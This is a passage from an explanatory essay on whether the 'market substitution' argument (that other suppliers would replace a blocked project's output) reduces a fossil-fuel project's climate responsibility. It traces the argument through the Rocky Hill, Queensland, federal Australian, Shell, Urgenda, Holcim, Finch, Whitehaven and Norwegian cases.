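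Likewise, Preston wrote, it did not matter that the mine's emissions were a small fraction of the world's, because climate change comes from many sources and people can only stop it by reducing many of them. He cited several courts that had said something similar. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), for example, the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that a step towards solving a problem is beyond challenge in court merely because it is small.

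This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the mine because its emissions equal only nine hours of the world's total. It does not answer the claim that other suppliers would replace the mine's coal, because the villagers are no better off if one bandit leaves his beans on the plates and another bandit eats them.

### What if every supplier said the same?

One objection to this argument is that every company can make it. If each of ten companies shows that the others would replace its coal, an authority that accepts the argument will approve all ten mines. Preston quoted a passage from *Urgenda* in which a Dutch appeal court rejected a similar argument from the Dutch state because every other state could say the same.

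Glover doubts that asking "what if everyone did it?" helps much. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how one describes the action. A full description of the scientist's choice must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If every scientist *in that position* accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. Ignoring what others will do can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then find itself the only one without weapons.

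Glover's objection works best for one scientist who can't influence the others. A government that approves many mines has more control over the alternatives. If it cites other mines in its own territory as the replacement, it is relying partly on its own future decisions. Suppose ten mines of equal size apply for approval, and if the government refused only one, other suppliers would replace 90% of its output. If a separate study assessed each mine this way, the savings would add up to one mine's emissions. If the government refused all ten, and suppliers elsewhere could replace only half of the coal, the saving would equal five mines' emissions.

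Preston had limited control over the supply of coking coal because he was ruling on a single application, and the vast majority of Australia's coking coal comes from Queensland, where New South Wales does not decide which mines open. The argument that everyone could make the same claim is therefore more useful to a government setting policy for a whole coalfield than to a judge deciding one case.

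Glover prefers to look for side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the weapons job might do something useful instead, and refusing on principle might slightly lower colleagues' opinion of weapons research. Sometimes each refusal makes the next more likely, which Glover calls a spiral. He compares it to a run on a currency, in which falling confidence drives away buyers, and this lowers confidence further.

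Preston's suggestion that India or Indonesia might follow Australia's example is an argument of this kind. The Coal Council gave it some unintended support by complaining that the ruling left the approval process in "confusion and uncertainty" and could create new obstacles for other mines in New South Wales. If so, fewer mines could expand to replace the lost coal.

But Glover admits that we often can't predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. Side effects can also be too weak to justify refusing. He describes an obscure scientist with a large family to support and little chance of finding other work, whose refusal would influence nobody. The claim that a refusal will set an example needs evidence, as does a company's claim about the coal market.

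Fairness is another reason to refuse. Glover accepts that it is unfair to stop pushing a car uphill while others carry on, because they then have to push harder. He sees nothing unfair in staying at home on election day if your party will win anyway, because that makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness may object to someone who doesn't do their part even if nobody else has to do more. On this view, a rich coal exporter could owe the world its share of the cuts even if those cuts changed nothing. Preston's point about developed countries taking the lead seems stronger as an argument about fairness than as a prediction about Indian mining policy.

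### Responsibility when someone else would have done it

Lawyers have long dealt with harms that would have happened anyway. They usually ask whether the harm would have occurred *but for* what the defendant did. This test gives a strange result when two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The test would excuse them both, because the house would still have burned if only one of them had lit a fire. Courts often avoid this result by treating each fire as a cause.

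Market substitution is closer to a case in which one person burns down a house while another stands by with matches, ready to do it if the first does not. Plainly, only the first person burned the house down. By the same reasoning, a mining company is responsible for the emissions from its coal even if a competitor was ready to supply the same customers.

Preston did not discuss cases like these. He found a causal link because the mine's emissions would raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which changes the climate. He relied on cases about many small contributions, including a 2006 ruling that the existence of many other contributors did not make a proposed New South Wales mine's emissions too remote to count. Those cases show that the Rocky Hill mine would be one cause of climate change, but they don't address a competitor that would replace it.

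The fire cases help in deciding who should answer for damage already done, but they are less helpful in deciding whether to refuse a permit, which is a choice about the future. If the second person will certainly light the fire, stopping the first will not save the house. The law still forbids both people to light it, whereas Preston could refuse one mine but its competitors could lawfully go on selling coal.

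Another argument is that people should not take part in a wrong, even if they can't prevent it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover suspects that people who follow it may be keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. He discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers about to shoot 20 captives offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots one. A visitor who follows the principle would refuse, and the soldiers would shoot all 20.

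Refusing a coal mine is an easier choice than the one in Williams's example. If the replacement coal is no dirtier, refusal does not make the climate worse, even when other suppliers replace all the blocked coal. The government gives up jobs and royalties, which it can reasonably decide to do. Carbon leakage would bring the choice closer to Williams's example, because refusal would then increase the harm it was supposed to avoid. Preston's finding that other Australian mines could supply the coal weakens his claim that refusal would prevent emissions, but it also makes it unlikely that refusal would increase them.

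### Choosing which mines to refuse

Preston did not adopt Steffen's rule against all new fossil fuel projects. He accepted that most of the world's coal, oil and gas has to stay in the ground, but people can still burn some of it, and somebody has to choose which. Steffen's rule gives priority to the mines that happened to get approval earliest, which Preston called "first in, best dressed". It also assumes that none of them will close early or cut its emissions. Preston preferred to judge each project on its merits, and he described two ways to take emissions into account.

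A project may emit so much that refusing it would meaningfully help keep emissions within the carbon budget. If several projects would emit similar amounts, it makes sense to refuse those that do more damage in other ways. Rocky Hill would have produced only about a third as much coal as the average mine in New South Wales. Preston thought the better reason for refusing it was its poor environmental and social performance relative to other projects.

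The absolute approach makes sense if replacement is incomplete. Because the substitution rate does not depend on a mine's size, refusing a mine ten times larger prevents roughly ten times the emissions. But Preston did not say how large a project has to be, and larger mines usually bring larger economic benefits. If replacement is complete, refusing even a huge mine prevents no emissions, so a court using this approach still has to decide how much other suppliers would replace.

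The relative approach can support refusal even if other mines would replace all of Rocky Hill's coal. If a mine in a less sensitive place can supply the same coal, refusing Rocky Hill protects the people of Gloucester without doing more harm to the climate. The finding that other Australian mines could meet demand then becomes a reason for refusal. But Preston did not compare Rocky Hill with any of the 13 mines he named, and if one of them expanded, its neighbours might face more noise and dust.

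The relative approach is much less useful to opponents of a mine in a remote area with few neighbours. They would have to rely mainly on the size of the mine's emissions, and the outcome could then depend on the substitution rate, which Preston never had to estimate.

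## Did other Australian decision-makers follow Rocky Hill?

Some did. The New South Wales planning commission rejected the market substitution argument when it refused another coal mine seven months after the Rocky Hill judgment, and Queensland's Land Court rejected it in 2022 after years of accepting it. At the federal level, a minister kept relying on the argument, and judges found nothing unlawful in that. These bodies could reach different conclusions because Preston's decision was not a precedent they had to follow.

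### Queensland's earlier coal cases

Preston had departed from a long run of decisions. Environmental Law Australia, a website that documents environmental litigation, lists eight earlier disputes, the first in 2005, in which the federal government, the Federal Court or the Queensland courts accepted some version of the argument that other suppliers would replace a blocked project. Three of the largest disputes concerned the Wandoan, Alpha and Carmichael mines in Queensland, which were planned mainly to sell thermal coal to power stations in Asia.

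In the Wandoan case of 2012, the Land Court's decision depended largely on the wording of Queensland's mining statute. The statute required the court to weigh environmental harm from the mining "operations". The court read this as covering harm from digging up the coal but not from burning it overseas. It also accepted that power stations would buy coal elsewhere if the mine did not open.

The Alpha case brought the argument before a higher court. The Land Court had accepted evidence that coal was plentiful and that power stations would burn the same amount with or without the mine. In 2014 it recommended that the state refuse the mine or impose stricter conditions to protect groundwater, but did not treat the emissions as a reason for refusal. Coast and Country, a group opposing the mine, argued on appeal that what other mines might do was legally irrelevant.

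In 2016, Queensland's Court of Appeal held that the Land Court could consider emissions from burning a mine's coal as part of the public interest, even though they did not come from the mining operations. It held that the Land Court could also consider whether those emissions would occur even if the mine were blocked. The Land Court had found as a fact that they would, and the appeal judges had no power to replace that finding with their own.

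The type of hearing therefore explains why the appeal failed, but not why the Land Court accepted the argument. The Land Court hears evidence and considers the merits, much as Preston did, although it only makes a recommendation. The statutes differed more than the hearings did, because a New South Wales planning policy expressly required Preston to consider downstream emissions, whereas objectors in Queensland had to raise them as part of the public interest.

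The evidence in Alpha and Rocky Hill differed less than the outcomes suggest. Both courts heard that other mines had plenty of coal. The Queensland court concluded from this that other mines would replace all of the blocked mine's coal, while Preston concluded that the world did not need the mine. Abundant coal tends to make the substitution rate high, but not necessarily 100%.

### Carmichael in the Federal Court

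Adani's original plan for the Carmichael mine would have produced about 4.7 billion tonnes of emissions over the mine's lifetime, including those from burning the coal. The Land Court accepted the substitution argument in 2015 and recommended approval with conditions. The mine also needed federal approval, which the environment minister, Greg Hunt, had granted two months earlier. The Australian Conservation Foundation challenged his decision in the Federal Court.

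Federal environmental law protects specific things, including the Great Barrier Reef and threatened species, but has no general test for a project's effect on the climate. The foundation therefore had to connect the mine's emissions to the reef, and it argued that Hunt had misunderstood his legal duties when he dismissed that connection.

Hunt wrote that the mine's net emissions depended on several unknowns, including whether its coal would replace coal from other suppliers, so he had not assumed perfect substitution. He said these unknowns made it hard to link the mine to any particular damage to the reef. In August 2016 the Federal Court held that he had considered the emissions and reached a conclusion that was open to him. An appeal failed the following year.

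Hunt and Preston faced the same gap in the evidence and filled it in opposite ways. Neither knew the substitution rate. Hunt treated the uncertainty as a reason to give the emissions no weight, and Preston weighed them in full. An estimate would have served both of them better. Burke's later report on Carmichael concluded that other mines would replace 50–77% of its coal. On the original plan, that leaves roughly 1.1 to 2.4 billion tonnes of extra emissions, before subtracting those from any other fuel that buyers would have used instead. (The mine Adani eventually opened is much smaller.)

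### Dartbrook, Bylong and the state's response

The Independent Planning Commission in New South Wales soon took up Preston's reasoning. In August 2019 it refused to let the Dartbrook mine operate for five more years, on climate reasoning that Environmental Law Australia describes as similar to Preston's. The same decision did allow the idle mine to restart. The company appealed, and a settlement in 2021 gave it the extra five years.

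The better example is Bylong, where KEPCO, a South Korean power company, wanted to open a large new mine. The commission refused the project in September 2019 and expressly rejected the market substitution argument. But as at Rocky Hill, it had other reasons for refusing, such as long-term damage to groundwater and farmland.

The argument was arguably stronger for Bylong than for Rocky Hill. KEPCO planned to send much of the coal to existing power stations in South Korea, which would need fuel from somewhere. However, it could close some of them or run them less during the roughly 25 years it planned to mine.

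KEPCO then asked the courts to overturn the refusal and lost twice. This was judicial review, so the judges did not decide whether Bylong's coal would have displaced other coal. The same limits on the judges' role that had protected Hunt's decision in the Carmichael case now protected a decision to reject the argument.

The commission had also started to regulate where coal went. In August 2019 it approved another mine, United Wambo, on condition that the owners prepare a plan to export coal only to countries that had joined the Paris Agreement or had similar climate policies. Market substitution is a serious problem for such a condition because, if buyers in other countries can get the same coal from another mine, the condition changes which customers each mine supplies but may hardly affect how much coal is burned.

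The mining industry objected, and in October 2019 the state government introduced a bill that would have banned planning conditions aimed at environmental effects outside Australia and removed the words "including downstream emissions" from the policy that Preston had applied. Planning authorities could then have ignored most of a coal mine's emissions without deciding whether other suppliers would replace its coal. The bill never became law.

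### Waratah and the change in Queensland

Queensland's Land Court departed from its earlier approach in *Waratah Coal v Youth Verdict* in November 2022. Waratah wanted to mine thermal coal in the Galilee Basin, the same region as Alpha and Carmichael. Burning the coal would release about 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Youth Verdict, a group of young Queenslanders, objected to the mine, together with the owners of a nature refuge above part of it.

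Waratah argued that the mine would not change total emissions because its coal would displace lower-quality coal. Fleur Kingham, the court's president, was not persuaded. She also rejected the idea that the emissions were someone else's responsibility because power stations overseas would produce them. The mine's purpose was to supply coal for burning, so in her view the decision to permit mining could not be separated from the emissions that followed. She added that those emissions would contribute to harm in Queensland wherever the coal was burned.

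Kingham did not have to declare Alpha wrong to reach this result. In 2016 the Court of Appeal had allowed the Land Court to consider replacement as a question of fact, and the answer to such a question can differ between cases when the evidence differs.

The law had also changed. Queensland's Human Rights Act 2019 required the court to act compatibly with human rights, and Kingham found that the mine would limit several, including the right to life and the cultural rights of First Nations peoples. She then had to decide whether the mine's benefits justified those limits. If other suppliers would have replaced all of the coal, Waratah could have argued that refusing the mine would do little to protect anyone's rights from climate change. Waratah failed to establish this, so it had to show that the economic benefits were worth the harm.

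Kingham doubted those benefits too. If the world cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, demand for thermal coal would fall and the mine might not stay profitable for its planned life. She recommended refusal, partly because of the damage to the refuge. Waratah began a court challenge but dropped it in early 2023, and the state refused the mine's environmental permit that April.

### Living Wonders: the argument survives in the Federal Court

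The outcome was different under federal law. In 2022 a small volunteer group, the Environment Council of Central Queensland, asked the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, to reconsider how her department was assessing a number of coal and gas projects. It sent her thousands of pages of evidence on how climate change threatened Australia's "living wonders", the group's name for the reefs, forests and animals that federal law protects.

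Plibersek accepted that climate change was harming these places and species but declined to change the assessments. Two of her decisions, on extensions to the Narrabri and Mount Pleasant mines in New South Wales, reached the Federal Court. Under the federal statute, an indirect effect counts only if the project is a "substantial cause" of it. Plibersek reasoned that the mines were unlikely to cause a net increase in global emissions, because other suppliers would meet the demand, and that any increase would be very small.

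In 2023, the Federal Court found no legal error in this, as Peel reported. Three appeal judges agreed in May 2024. They recognised that the statute was poorly suited to dealing with climate change, but regarded that as a problem for Parliament.

A judge can uphold reasoning like Plibersek's while thinking it mistaken. Suppose a judge concludes that other mines would replace about 70% of the coal, but the minister concluded that they would replace nearly all of it. In a merits review, the judge would use the 70% figure. In judicial review, the judge has to ask whether the minister misread the statute, ignored something she had to consider, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable person could have reached. Disagreeing with the minister's figure, even by a wide margin, usually isn't enough to overturn the decision.

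The Tenth Circuit was also conducting judicial review when it called perfect substitution irrational, so this can't be the full explanation. One difference is that the Bureau of Land Management was comparing emissions with and without its leases, and assuming perfect substitution made the two equal. Plibersek was deciding whether a mine would be a substantial cause of harm to a particular protected place or species, which is much harder for opponents to show. She also had a second reason that did not depend on other suppliers.

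The second reason mattered because a minister who gave up the substitution argument entirely could still have called Mount Pleasant's contribution very small. The mine's expansion would add about 870 million tonnes of emissions over 22 years. By a rough calculation, if other mines replaced 75% of the coal with coal of the same quality, the net increase would be nearly 220 million tonnes, or 10 million a year. That is about as much as a couple of million cars emit, but only around 0.02% of the world's annual emissions. Preston had refused to accept smallness as an excuse, but he was deciding whether to approve a mine, not whether it met a statutory test of causation.

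### Mount Pleasant in the state courts

Mount Pleasant's opponents did better under state law. The planning commission had approved the expansion in 2022. The Land and Environment Court dismissed a challenge from the Denman group of local residents in August 2024, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed that decision in July 2025. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the appeal judges held that a planning authority must consider how climate change will affect a project's surroundings as well as how the project will affect the climate. The commission had not properly considered the effect on the surroundings.

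In this ruling, the court largely did not address market substitution. It required the commission to consider climate effects near the mine, such as heat, fire and drought, but did not decide how much of the mine's coal other suppliers would replace. A developer could still argue that those local effects would be the same without its mine.

MACH Energy, the owner, appealed to the High Court and lost by three judges to two in October 2026. Drugmand notes that the majority relied on different grounds from the Court of Appeal. The state's planning policy required the commission to consider imposing conditions that would minimise emissions "to the greatest extent practicable", and the majority held that this included emissions from customers burning the coal. Hilson (2026), in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation*, explains that the commission had to show it had considered conditions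 to limit Scope 3 emissions, and that just saying it had thought about those emissions was not enough.

If the 2019 bill had passed, its ban on conditions aimed at effects outside Australia would have made it much harder for the residents to win on this ground.

The High Court's reading makes market substitution less useful to a developer at the first stage. The question under the policy is how far conditions could reduce *this mine's* emissions, and a competitor's coal has no bearing on that. But the developer can raise the argument again when the commission chooses the conditions. The most obvious way to cut Scope 3 emissions is to limit how much coal the company mines, which works like a partial refusal.

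Mondaq's *Assessing Scope 3 Emissions* says the expansion would produce an extra 406 million tonnes of coal and about 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.16 tonnes for each tonne of coal. Cutting output by 100 million tonnes would reduce the mine's gross emissions by 216 million tonnes. If other mines replaced 75% of the lost coal, world emissions would fall by about 54 million tonnes. A commission could reasonably want both figures before deciding whether the condition was worth imposing, though the policy's wording seems to require it to consider the gross figure.

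The ruling may have limited influence outside New South Wales. Hilson thinks it has important implications for other countries, but notes that much of it depends on very specific wording in the state's legislation. In *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact*, environmental and planning lawyers told Law360 Australia that this narrow legal basis could limit its effect.

### Parliament steps in again

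Politicians responded quickly. The day after the ruling, The Queenslander's *'Bulletproof': laws set to protect coal after ruling* (2026) reported that a state premier had promised to strengthen the laws protecting fossil fuels. On 21 November, the New South Wales parliament passed its special law for Mount Pleasant.

The law gives MACH Energy less than its original approval did. The 2022 approval would have let the mine produce up to 21 million tonnes a year until 2048. According to MiningMX, the new law allows up to 16.5 million tonnes a year until 2032 or until the company gets a new planning approval. At that rate, the mine would produce about 99 million tonnes in six years. To continue beyond 2032, the company will have to apply again. The commission will then have to consider conditions on Scope 3 emissions, unless the state also changes its planning policy.

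The government defended the law mainly as a way to save jobs. MACH Energy had warned that up to 400 workers could lose their jobs, and the law required the company to sign an agreement protecting employment. Smith (2026), in *Jobs Guarantee signed for 738 permanent workers at Mount Pleasant mine*, reported in early December that the agreement was in place. The jobs argument is politically stronger than market substitution because it does not depend on an economic forecast. If a mine in Indonesia replaced the coal, the climate might be no better off, but the Hunter Valley would still lose the jobs.

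In November 2025 the Australian parliament passed the largest changes to its main environmental statute in 25 years, and they make the argument less necessary. Developers will have to disclose their expected Scope 1 and 2 emissions but not Scope 3, which makes up about 98% of the emissions from a coal mine like Mount Pleasant. Parliament also did not add a general climate test. A minister who does not have to count Scope 3 emissions has little reason to claim that other mines would cause them anyway.

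In *High Court coal mine ruling factors in exported emissions*, Jonson and Buckley (2026) asked why the federal government was not taking exported emissions into account as the High Court had required in New South Wales. Buckley is the energy analyst who gave evidence for the residents at Rocky Hill.

### Coal approvals in late 2026

The largest recent approval is for Hunter Valley Operations, a thermal coal complex that can produce 26 million tonnes a year. The state planning commission approved a 19-year extension on 30 September 2026, according to Enerdata's *Australia's NSW approves extension for 26 Mt/year Hunter Valley coal complex* (2026). That was a week before the High Court ruled on Mount Pleasant, and the New South Wales Greens predicted that the approval would run into legal trouble as a result. The federal government still approved the extension in early December, according to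 MiningMX's *Australia approves major coal mine extension to operate until 2045* (2026). The Point's *Labor approves NSW’s biggest coal mine expansion in wake of COP31* (2026) puts the additional coal at 429 million tonnes.

Hunter Valley Operations and Mount Pleasant are in the same region and sell much the same product. Together they are now permitted to produce up to 42.5 million tonnes a year. If either owner argued that the other mine would replace its coal, it would be relying on capacity that the same governments approved within a few weeks of approving its own.

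The market substitution argument can conflict with another common argument for coal, that a mine is needed to secure supply. In a smaller approval, the Independent Planning Commission allowed the Chain Valley underground mine to operate for two more years, until the end of 2029, and produce up to 2.8 million tonnes a year. One of its reasons was that the mine would ensure a reliable supply of coal to the nearby Vales Point power station. That reason is weaker if other mines could easily replace Chain Valley's output, because refusing the extension would then put little electricity at risk. A developer can argue that replacement coal would arrive too late or cost too much, but a higher price would give the power station's operator a reason to burn less.

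## Why did a Dutch court accept the claim in the case against Shell?

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned an order that would have made Shell cut its carbon dioxide emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030. It reasoned in part that other companies could sell the fuel that Shell stopped selling. But the judges accepted this argument only for fuel that Shell buys from other producers and resells. They did not decide what would happen if Shell itself pumped less oil and gas.

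Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups had won the order in 2021. On appeal, they asked for cuts of 35% or 25% as fallbacks. The foundation Milieu en Mens joined the case on Shell's side.

### A duty to cut emissions, but no percentage

The court held that Shell had a climate duty under Dutch law's unwritten "social standard of care", which is the conduct that society can expect of a company even when no statute requires it. To decide what this standard required of Shell, the judges looked at human rights law and at international guidelines that Shell had endorsed. They concluded that companies that contribute significantly to climate change, and have the power to help limit it, must reduce their emissions. Shell argued that only lawmakers could impose such a duty. The judges disagreed, because neither Dutch nor European lawmakers had said that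 following existing climate rules was enough.

The judges then had to decide whether the duty required a 45% cut. For Scopes 1 and 2, they saw no need for an order because Shell already planned a slightly larger cut and was well on the way to making it. That left Scope 3, which Milieudefensie estimated made up about 95% of Shell's emissions.

The 45% figure is a global average across all sectors, taken from scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. The judges gave an example of why it might not suit Shell, which sells no coal. If a company that burns coal switches to gas from Shell, Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise, but the world's emissions may fall.

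The judges also looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, but the experts disagreed. Even in Milieudefensie's own summary of their evidence, the necessary cut ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The judges would not turn any of these numbers into a legal obligation for one company, and that was enough to defeat the Scope 3 claim. They treated Shell's market substitution argument as an additional reason, so the claim would have failed without it.

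### Why resale made the difference

About a third of Shell's reported Scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it had produced, and the rest came from fuel it had bought and resold. The 2021 order let Shell choose how to cut emissions, and Milieudefensie had not challenged that part of the order, so Shell could comply just by reselling less fuel.

Suppose Shell's Scope 3 emissions are 100 units, with 33 from its own production and 67 from resale. To cut the total to 55, it could reduce resale emissions by 45 units and keep its own production unchanged. It could even stop reselling altogether and produce two-thirds more oil and gas than it does now.

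When a government refuses a coal mine, the coal stays in the ground and other suppliers have to dig more to replace it. But if Shell stops reselling another company's oil, that company can sell the same oil through somebody else. No output is lost, so the formula for the substitution rate doesn't apply. World emissions fall only if losing Shell as a middleman makes fuel more expensive or harder to get.

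The two sides disagreed about whether other suppliers would replace Shell's sales. Richard Druce, an economist whose reports Shell relied on, noted that the energy trader Enron's bankruptcy in 2001 affected the oil market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over its business. Milieudefensie replied that Shell would be much harder to replace, because its trading arm runs tankers and storage terminals and lends money to independent producers. The judges answered that the order did not require Shell to close any of these operations, so a rival could take over Shell's sales and, if necessary, pay Shell's trading arm to ship and store the fuel.

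Milieudefensie's experts also cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for each unit of production lost. The judges rejected the comparison because the research concerned a whole region and because it concerned production rather than resale. The second objection is much stronger than the first, since production and resale do differ, whereas the substitution rate does not depend on how much output is lost.

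Under Dutch law, a claimant needs a sufficient interest in the order it requests. The judges assessed this by comparing the situation with and without the order. If Shell could comply without reducing world emissions, the order would not protect the Dutch residents whose interests the groups were defending. The judges found that Milieudefensie had not shown that emissions would fall, but they did not go as far as finding that emissions would stay the same.

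Milieudefensie also argued that an order against Shell would make other companies more cautious about investing in fossil fuels. The judges called this too speculative. Preston's similar suggestion in the Rocky Hill case had no more evidence to support it.

### New oil and gas fields

The judges were more critical of Shell's plans to produce fuel. Shell expected to invest around $40 billion in oil and gas production between 2023 and 2025 and another $60 billion by 2030, with more than half going to fields that were not yet producing. Once a company has paid for wells and pipelines, running them is cheap, so it has a reason to keep selling fuel at prices that are hard for cleaner energy to match. The judges thought it plausible that the world would have to limit both the supply of fossil fuels and the demand for them, and wrote that the planned investments "may be at odds with this". But the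 groups had asked for a percentage cut in emissions, not a ban on new fields, so the judges left the question open.

Shell could comply with the order by cutting either production or resale, but the choice greatly affects world emissions. In the example above, suppose Shell makes its 45-unit cut by ending all its own production and reselling 12 fewer units. If other producers replace 57% of the fuel Shell no longer pumps, as in the average estimate for oil, world emissions fall by about 14 units. If Shell makes the whole cut by reselling less, world emissions may not fall at all.

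In May 2025 Milieudefensie announced a second case, this time about production, saying that Shell had another 700 oil and gas fields in the pipeline (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2025). The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Background of the Shell litigation*, sees this as part of a trend in which claimants ask courts to require specific conduct instead of an overall result.

An order against new fields would stop Shell from complying by reselling less, but Shell might sell its rights to a company that would drill the same fields. The order would bind only Shell, whereas a government's refusal to permit a field stops anyone from drilling there. Milieudefensie may therefore need evidence about who else would want these fields, as well as about the world oil market.

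### Critics and defenders of the ruling

In *The Substitution Effect*, Pathak objects that the judges used the "but-for" test of causation, which doesn't suit climate change because many emitters cause it together. Pathak prefers the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's test, which counts something as a cause if it contributes to the process that produces the harm, even if it was not necessary. Under this test, if several people push a car over a cliff, each of them is a cause, even if the others could have done it without that person.

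This, like the example of the two fires, helps decide who is responsible for past damage. But the Dutch judges had already accepted that Shell was partly responsible for climate change, and they were asking whether a particular order would help. Pathak also writes that reducing Shell's emissions would still limit the overall damage if other companies carried on. That is at least partly true of oil that Shell leaves in the ground, but not of oil that another company sells in Shell's place.

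A critic could make a better case against placing the burden of proof on the environmental group. Shell knows far more than the group does about its own contracts and customers, and about how easily a rival could take them over. If the party with the information doesn't have to produce it, a court may reject a useful order for lack of evidence. Shifting the burden might not have changed the result on resale, though, because Shell did offer some evidence and its explanation makes economic sense.

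Many defenders of the appeal ruling argue more broadly that courts should not set limits for companies at all. Shell took this position before the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Bergkamp, a lawyer who assisted Milieu en Mens in the case, agrees in *Milieudefensie heeft ongelijk* (2026) that climate policy is a matter for the legislator. The appeal judges had rejected this argument, so it supports the outcome but not their reasoning.

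Market substitution does give the defenders a practical reason to prefer legislation, because a law can bind every seller at once and a ruling against one company cannot. The European Union's second emissions trading system, for example, will make all suppliers of fuel for road transport and buildings buy allowances from a limited total. If a customer leaves Shell for a rival, the emissions from the rival's fuel will count toward the same limit.

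Milieudefensie's lawyers replied that governments have had decades to solve the problem and have failed. In their *Notes of the Oral Arguments* (Fruytier and Cox, 2026), they argue that states struggle to regulate multinational companies, which can relocate if national law becomes too demanding. Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022. The lawyers also say that only four countries emit more carbon dioxide than Shell. This comparison must include emissions from Shell's customers, and much of that total would be counted under other companies instead if Shell stopped reselling fuel.

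The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 22 May 2026. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Donovan (2026) noted in *Big Oil on Trial* that the case was still pending in mid-October. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the Advocate General, who advises the court, is expected to publish an opinion by early 2027, and the judges are expected to rule in the second or third quarter of that year. To revive the Scope 3 claim, Milieudefensie has to overcome both reasons for its defeat. The finding about resale will be harder to overturn because the Supreme Court reviews points of law and does not normally reconsider the facts.

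### Urgenda: the same court and a different answer

The Hague Court of Appeal had been much less receptive to a similar argument six years earlier. The Urgenda foundation had sued the Dutch state, and in 2015 a district court ordered the state to cut national emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The state appealed, arguing among other things that the cuts would cause carbon leakage, meaning that emissions would move to other countries. In 2018 the appeal judges found that the state had not substantiated this risk. They also rejected the argument that one country could refuse to act because others were not doing enough, reasoning that every state could say the same and no court could then offer an effective remedy. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019.

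In the Shell case, the appeal judges agreed with the Supreme Court's view in *Urgenda* that every reduction in emissions helps, but wrote that an order against one company would not necessarily produce a reduction. The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the Dutch state can regulate every power station and factory in the country. Emissions escape its control only if production moves abroad, which usually takes time and money, whereas Shell's customers can switch to another seller without anyone building anything.

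The judges in *Urgenda* could also rely on a broad agreement among climate scientists and governments that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020, and they ordered the minimum, 25%. No comparable agreement existed for individual oil companies.

The warning about every state excusing itself also applies to oil traders, at least in principle. If courts ordered all of them to sell less, no rival could replace the lost sales. But the Dutch judges, like Preston, were ruling on only one company.

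### Holcim: too early to dismiss the case

In December 2025 a court in the Swiss canton of Zug agreed to hear the Indonesian islanders' case against the cement maker Holcim, which had raised market substitution in its defence. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that the court called every single contribution essential for counteracting climate change and held that the existence of other emitters did not alter the merits of the case.

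The decision in the Holcim case was preliminary, so the islanders did not yet have to prove how much an order would reduce world emissions. Holcim is also a manufacturer. If it makes less cement, competitors have to make more to replace it, whereas Shell's competitors could sell fuel that somebody had already produced. The Dutch judges ruled after a full appeal with expert evidence, and Holcim may still try to prove, when its case reaches that stage, that competitors would replace its cement.

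### Approvals in Britain and Norway

British and Norwegian judges considered the argument in cases about permits, much like the American courts reviewing environmental studies. In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered four new oil wells in Surrey, which the county council had approved after an assessment that left out emissions from burning the oil. The court held that these emissions were effects of the project, so the approval was unlawful. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, also cited a United Nations report's estimate that leaving a barrel of oil undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. Milieudefensie's experts gave the Dutch judges the same range. The estimate was relevant in Surrey, where the dispute was about extracting oil, but much less useful in the Dutch dispute about reselling it.

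Three months after *Finch*, the High Court in London ruled on a proposed coking coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England. The minister who approved the mine in 2022 had accepted that steelmakers would burn about the same amount of coal with or without it. Mr Justice Holgate cancelled the approval and called the assumption that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions "legally flawed". As in the Tenth Circuit's Wyoming case, the government had relied on near-perfect substitution and could not defend its reasoning.

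The EFTA Court, which interprets European rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gave an advisory opinion on three Norwegian oil and gas fields in May 2025. It said authorities must consider emissions from burning the fuel before they approve extraction, because these are likely to be significant effects of the project. In November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the fields' production approvals. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026) finds both advances and setbacks in what that judgment requires of environmental assessments.

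Under *Finch* and the EFTA Court opinion, a developer's assessment must start by counting combustion emissions, even if they occur elsewhere. The developer may still argue that other producers would have supplied some of the fuel, but the public can then see the gross figure and judge how far to reduce it in light of that argument.

### Why the courts divide

The courts disagree partly because they were answering different questions.

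| Case | What the judges were deciding | Who had to support a claim about replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell (2024) | Whether to order one company to cut emissions | The claimants, who had to show the order would work | Accepted for resale |
| *Urgenda* (2018) | Whether to order a state to cut emissions | The state, which had to show leakage | Rejected |
| Holcim (2025) | Whether to hear a case | Neither side yet | Rejected as a reason to stop the case |
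| Rocky Hill (2019) | Whether to approve a mine | The developer | Rejected |
| Whitehaven (2024) | Whether an approval was lawful | The minister, who had to have a lawful basis for it | Rejected |

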